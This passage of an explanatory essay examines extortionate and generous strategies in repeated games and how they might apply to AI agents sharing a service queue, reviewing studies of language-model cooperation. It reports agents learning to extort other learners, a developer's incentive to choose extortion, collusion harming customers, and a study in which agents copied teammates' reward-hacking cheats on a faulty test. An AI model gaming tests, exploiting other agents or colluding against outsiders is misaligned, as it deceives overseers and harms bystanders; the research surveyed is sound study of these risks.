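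Knight and colleagues then ran a tournament with 204 strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 earned more than its opponent in 85% of its matches but finished 200th by average score, with 1.82 points per round against 2.94 for the winner. Both players defected in 65% of its rounds. The best strategies, which had been trained to score highly, cooperated with one another but extorted some of the weaker entrants. Extortion therefore worked best when a player used it selectively. But the entrants were ready-made programs, so the low ranking of the pure extortioners is weak evidence of how they would do against agents that learn over many games.

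Recognising extortion in the group of four is harder than noticing that the agent contributes too little. If all three learners always contribute, the agent contributes in 46% of the rounds. An agent that ignored them and contributed at random 46% of the time would give everyone the same average payoffs. A learner has to vary its own contributions to find out whether the agent is responding to them.

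A learner that defects while the other two keep contributing lowers the extortionate agent's contribution rate from 46% to 31%. The agent tends to repeat its last action, so its contributions come in runs and the difference takes a long time to show. The learner would need around 550 rounds of each behaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by a standard statistical estimate. A learner that explores only occasionally may never work out how the agent responds to its actions.

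### Agents that learn to extort

A developer can produce an extortioner without knowing the theory. According to *AI Finds A Way*, agents trained with the opponent-shaping method M-FOS learned zero-determinant extortion on their own, which surprised the researchers. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced the method, notes that a target could in principle escape by recognising that the extortioner can also change its strategy, and punishing it until it does. This punishment doesn't work if the extortioner is committed to its strategy.

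Other training methods lead to similar behaviour. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compares several ways of shaping an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All of them reached extortion-like strategies against naive learners, which treat the other player as a fixed part of their surroundings. The same happened in a larger game where players collect coins.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) finds that one such learned strategy resembles the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson. Unlike them, it maximises the agent's total payoff over the whole course of the opponent's learning, so it also has to get the opponent to start cooperating. An agent that always defects can raise its long-term payoff by sometimes rewarding an opponent's cooperation, so training moves it away from pure defection.

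Language models can learn to exploit each other too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes experiments with copies of Gemma 2, a small model from Google. Two copies that each learned to maximise their own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 1 point per round. In the main test, one copy was a shaper, which updated only after every five 20-round games and saw a running count of past outcomes. The other copy updated after every game. The shaper learned to steer its opponent into exploitable outcomes. In games that reward coordination, the same training method improved the results for both copies, so the method favours neither extortion nor cooperation.

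An agent can be extorted even when its network is no longer being updated. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against many simple strategies, until it could work out the best response to an unfamiliar opponent during a single game. They then froze its network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because an agent that looks for the best response will cooperate with an extortioner once it discovers that cooperating raises its payoff.

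The extortioner's earnings depended on the training method. Mutual cooperation would have earned each player 1 per round. An extortioner trained with the researchers' own method earned only about 0.9. One trained with a standard reinforcement learning method earned about 1.25, although its behaviour was more irregular and less like textbook extortion. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether the second extortioner was better or its target was easier to exploit.

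Two of these extortioners became more cooperative when trained against each other, unlike two fixed extortioners, which can't adapt to each other's demands. With the standard method, some pairs later went back to defecting.

These experiments all pair one extortioner with one learner. Learning to extort several independent learners in a public goods game would be harder, because the agent would have to find a strategy that makes it worthwhile for each of them to give in.

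## How far does the model carry over to deployed AI agents?

The model fits best where a few agents share a resource for a long time and nobody manages it for them. Real deployments usually break at least one of its assumptions. Language-model agents also respond less reliably to payoffs than the model's learners do, and are more easily swayed by wording and example.

### Four firms and one queue

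Suppose four firms each run an AI agent that sends requests to the same online service. The service handles 100 requests a minute, so a queue forms at busy times. Each agent has 20 requests that could wait for a quieter hour, and it contributes by postponing them. This shortens the queue by 20 requests, so everyone's urgent work, including the agent's own, gets through 12 seconds sooner. If postponing is as bad for a firm as 20 seconds of waiting, every player gets back 12/20, or 0.6, of each contribution. With four players, r is 2.4, as in the running example, and one unit of payoff equals 20 seconds of waiting avoided.

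These numbers are illustrative, and the cost of postponing is the hardest one to estimate. It also decides what a single agent can do.

| Cost of postponing | r | What one agent can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 seconds | 3 to 4 | Make contributing worthwhile whatever the other learners steadily do |
| 16 to 24 seconds | 2 to 3 | Protect full cooperation that already exists |
| 24 to 48 seconds | 1 to 2 | Neither |

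In a larger group, whether a lone agent can deter a defector depends on whether the provider raises capacity. If 20 firms share the same 100 requests a minute, each contribution still saves each firm 12 seconds and r rises to 12, just above the required n/2, which is 10. If the provider raises capacity to 500 requests a minute, the saving falls to 2.4 seconds and r stays at 2.4, far below 10.

The payoffs are linear only while there is a queue, because once it is empty, postponing more requests saves nobody any time. A service that blocks everyone when traffic passes a limit creates a different game, because one firm's restraint can determine whether anybody gets served.

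### Where the assumptions fail

Deterrence works only in a group that stays together. A firm that stops postponing saves 8 seconds per round, but loses 12 in each later round in which a strict tit-for-tat agent stops too. The threat therefore works only if the chance of another round is above 2/3, which means the game lasts more than three rounds on average. It also fails in the last round if everyone knows that round is the last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models that were told how many rounds they would play. In ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

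The group can also change while the same firms remain in it, because a firm that updates its agent may make it much more or less cooperative. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

The agent can cope with some imperfect observation because its strategy depends only on how many others contributed. It can estimate that number from the total load if the batches are about equal in size. Random swings in demand then act like observation errors, which the generous agent tolerates better than strict tit-for-tat does.

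Unequal payoffs are a bigger problem. If one firm loses 30 seconds by postponing, rather than 20, it saves 18 seconds by defecting and loses at most 12 when the agent responds, so no strategy can deter it. An agent playing strict tit-for-tat then stops contributing for good, because it contributes only after all three learners have, and the other two learners lose their reason to contribute. A zero-determinant agent still ties its contribution rate to the others' average rate. But if it doesn't know how much time each firm loses by postponing, it can't tell which payoff relation it is enforcing, and a strategy meant to be fair may give it a higher or lower payoff than the others.

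The model also assumes that nobody can exclude the agent, which protects an extortioner. If the other firms persuade the provider to shut the agent out, its requests disappear from the queue, which is at least as good for them as if it always contributed. Each of the three would then earn at least 1.4, instead of the 1.08 it earns with the extortionate twin. A generous agent is more likely to be removed by its own firm. It never earns more than its co-players' average, so a firm that compares each agent's score with the rest of its group will replace it.

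Finally, the others cannot check that the strategy is fixed, since a developer can change it with an update. Even without updates, instructing a language model to follow the strategy would be a weak commitment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. By contrast, ordinary code with a random number generator can carry out the eight probabilities exactly.

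### What language models contribute

Bin Tareaf's tests also included a public goods game, and three other studies had language models play similar games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used all-or-nothing contributions, as in the running example. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let players join an institution whose members could reward or punish each other. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added players that always contribute everything. The table leaves out the games with those added players.

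| Study | Players | r | Models | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Mistral Large | Roughly 40–60% at first, then falling; higher when r is higher |
| Bin Tareaf | 4 | 1.6 | 11 open models | Close to half at first for 8 models; by round ten, higher for 7, unchanged for 3, lower for 1 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 7 | 1.6 | 4 conventional models; o1 and o3-mini versions | 69–94% for the conventional models, 27–63% for the reasoning models |
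| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 3 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | About 55% at first, then falling |

Many of these models don't behave like the selfish learners in the theory, or like people, whose contributions usually decline. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, come closest to selfish play. Most of the models in the table are now small or old, and Affonso's figures give reason not to assume that their successors behave the same way.

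A different game tests more cleanly whether payoffs drive the contributions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players with 40 units each contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, all of them may lose what they have kept. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only reduce what they kept. Three models could usually identify which choice paid more on average, but this hardly changed what they did.

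Instructions had a larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3 when it was told that only its own payoff mattered. A firm that tells its agent to save the firm's own time may therefore get one that behaves much more like the model's selfish learner.

### Do they respond to a conditional co-player?

When playing a single opponent, some language models cooperate more if its strategy is generous than if it is extortionate. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against the kinds of extortionate and generous strategies that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had tested on students. The reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with the generous strategies, but the gap ranged from 2 points for Olmo-3-7B to 53 for Qwen3-8B. The students' gap was 34 points. The two models without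 special reasoning training cooperated almost equally with both kinds of strategy.

Against extortion, the reasoning models often ended up near mutual defection, although cooperating would have earned them more in the long run. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests this happened because the model often calculated only the current round's payoff, which is always higher for defecting. With a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the best total, its gap between generous and extortionate opponents rose to 80 points.

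Affonso's data also vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation. An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), found OpenAI's models highly cooperative and Google's ruthless, nearly the reverse of what Affonso found for several newer versions.

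In the group of four, a reciprocating model could make it worthwhile for another player to contribute. If the committed agent is fair and one learner responds to the group's average contribution as Opus 4.6 responded to a single opponent, a third player would gain about 0.15 per round by always contributing, instead of losing 0.2. But it isn't known whether models that reciprocate with one opponent also do so in a group.

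The six-player risk game doesn't settle the question. Some of its scripted partners contributed the group's average from the previous round, rounded to an allowed amount. When one model played with five such partners, its choice moved the average too little to change the rounded amount, so the partners contributed 2 units every round, whatever the model did.

### One fixed agent in a group of ten

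Hu and colleagues came closest to testing the developer's plan with language models. In 108 games of ten rounds, none, one or two of the ten players were programs that contributed all their wealth every round. Without such a program, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round in the baseline condition. Adding one program almost stopped the decline in the other players' contributions, and with two, those contributions rose slightly. Showing everyone what each player had contributed slowed the decline about as much as one program did.

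With more fixed contributors in the group, however, the models gave less relative to what they expected the others to give, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding. In a final one-shot game with nine supposed strangers, earlier experience with fixed contributors had no significant overall effect.

These results can't show what a conditional agent would do, and the game favours cooperation more than the standard one does. Players kept their wealth from round to round and chose what share of it to contribute. If the others always contribute half their wealth, a token given in the first round costs the giver 0.7 at once but makes the others richer, and their larger contributions repay the loss by the third round. Some contributions may therefore have been profitable for the players who made them.

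A better test would put a fair agent into the three-player game that Huynh and colleagues used in 2025, with r at 2.9. Because r is above n − 1, each model would have a selfish reason to contribute. In the other three studies, r is below n/2, which is too low for a single agent to deter a defector in a standard game.

### Behaviour that spreads by example

Learners in the theory change their behaviour because of what they earn, but language-model agents may also respond to what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also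 copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Punishing cheating did not stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Honest agents gave little protection unless they posted warnings. With 64 of them placed in each network, cheating on the first problem rose to 30% within three rounds if they said nothing and to 12% if they posted warnings.

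This creates a problem for a committed agent, since it punishes defection by defecting. When strict tit-for-tat responds to one defector, the two remaining contributors see two players defecting instead of one. The extortionate twin sets a poor example because it withholds its contribution in 54% of the rounds even when everyone else contributes. An unconditional contributor always sets a good example but gives the other players no selfish reason to contribute.

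It is uncertain how strongly this applies to public goods games. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission to cheat and supplies working code. Defecting in a public goods game requires no code, so only the permission explanation carries over. But the warnings suggest that an agent that can send messages should explain why it is withholding its contribution.

### Learning in a conversation and learning in the weights

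The language models in these studies did not change their weights, the numbers learned in training, during play. They adapted only to the text they were given, and could lose what they had learned once that text was gone. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, while 32% of agents without that experience cheated. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A committed agent facing such players may have to start over each session. Ten to thirty rounds are also far too few for these players to work out a noisy strategy like the extortionate twin's from play alone.

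Agents that adapt in this way also tend to stay close to their initial behavior. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports this for language models that managed a shared resource, and attributes it partly to the models not explicitly copying one another's strategies. How much the group contributes at the start then matters more than the committed agent's incentives. This helps a group that begins by contributing and hurts one that doesn't.

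Programs that update their strategies during play are closer to the learners in the theory, but the evidence on groups of them is discouraging. In *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025) simulated firms that each choose how much to produce, where higher total output lowers the price. One firm used a fixed zero-determinant strategy that always earned it the average profit of its rivals. This led a single learning rival to restrict output, which raised both firms' profits, but it failed to do so with two learning rivals.

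Firms also adapt by replacing one model with another. Huynh and colleagues simulated this in their risk game by letting models that earned more displace the others. Within a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way would have met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its share at moderate and high risk. A generous agent would therefore be more likely to survive if its firm compared it with agents in other groups.

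Mixing agents doesn't always help cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), three models played public goods games and two other dilemmas, and large groups came to play selfishly when agents imitated successful strategies. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in the public goods game.

### Means that the single agent lacks

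A developer who can use more than one agent's contribution could avoid several of the earlier limits. The table applies to the group of four at r = 2.4 unless it gives another value.

| Means | Limit it lifts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing or rewarding individual learners | The agent no longer has to hurt steady contributors to reach a defector | A fine or bonus above 0.4 per round, and knowledge of who contributed |
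| Paying learners to contribute | Contributing pays even if nobody else does it | More than 0.4 per contribution |
| Two coordinated agents | They can deter a lone defector whenever r is above 1.33, instead of 2 | Control of half the group |
| Announcing the strategy | Learners don't have to discover it by trial and error | Learners that understand and believe the announcement |

Each contribution by a learner brings the agent 0.6, so the agent can pay the learner slightly more than 0.4 for it and still come out ahead. In general, such payments cover their own cost only if r is above n/2, the same limit as before. Below that, the developer has to subsidise the group.

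Punishment can cost the agent even less. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, so at that rate a fine of 0.4 would cost the agent about 0.13. But language models may contribute less when every player can punish. In Bin Tareaf's groups, where every player had that option, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with usable comparisons, and contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. This result is weak evidence about how models would respond to a single agent that fines only defectors by a fixed rule.

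Announcements suit language models because the models can read them. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, the one-sentence reminder had a large effect on one model and none on another. But an announcement doesn't change payoffs, so it can't make contributing worthwhile if the agent's strategy doesn't already do so.

### Who chooses the baseline?

The developer alone chooses the baseline. If the other firms don't change their behaviour, switching from the generous twin to the extortionate one saves the developer's firm 4.3 seconds per round, while each of the others loses 6.5. Models that habitually contribute may never react strongly enough to make the switch unprofitable, and those in Jung and colleagues' study that treated all opponents alike would be easy to exploit. Developers therefore have the strongest commercial incentive to choose extortion when the other agents are compliant.

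The other firms would find it hard to detect this from ordinary play, but an auditor who controls all three co-players can test the agent directly. If the co-players contribute every round, a generous agent that starts by contributing never stops, while the extortionate twin has less than a 1% chance of contributing 20 times in a row. Milder extortion takes longer to detect. With a slope of 0.95 and the same φ, the auditor would need about 130 rounds for the same confidence. The audit is useful only if the firm deploys the version that the auditor tested, so each update needs a new audit.

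Publishing the strategy does not by itself protect the other firms. In D'Arcangelo and colleagues' trust game, extortion worked better when targets could see the strategy they faced. Disclosure protects the other firms if someone can act on it, such as a provider that refuses access to agents with a baseline below full cooperation.

The case for a committed agent is strongest in a group without any such authority. A fair agent needs no power over the others, no money to pay them and no record of who did what, and its expected payoff never falls far behind theirs. If the group already cooperates and r is high enough, a stricter agent can help keep it cooperating.

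In the queue, though, the provider could give each firm a quota or charge more at busy times. Either would deal with the dilemma without letting one competitor discipline the rest and hurt bystanders. Cooperation among the agents may also harm people outside the group. In the market that Ueda and colleagues studied, the firms cooperate by colluding against their customers. When three firms collude fully, their total output falls by a third and the price rises.
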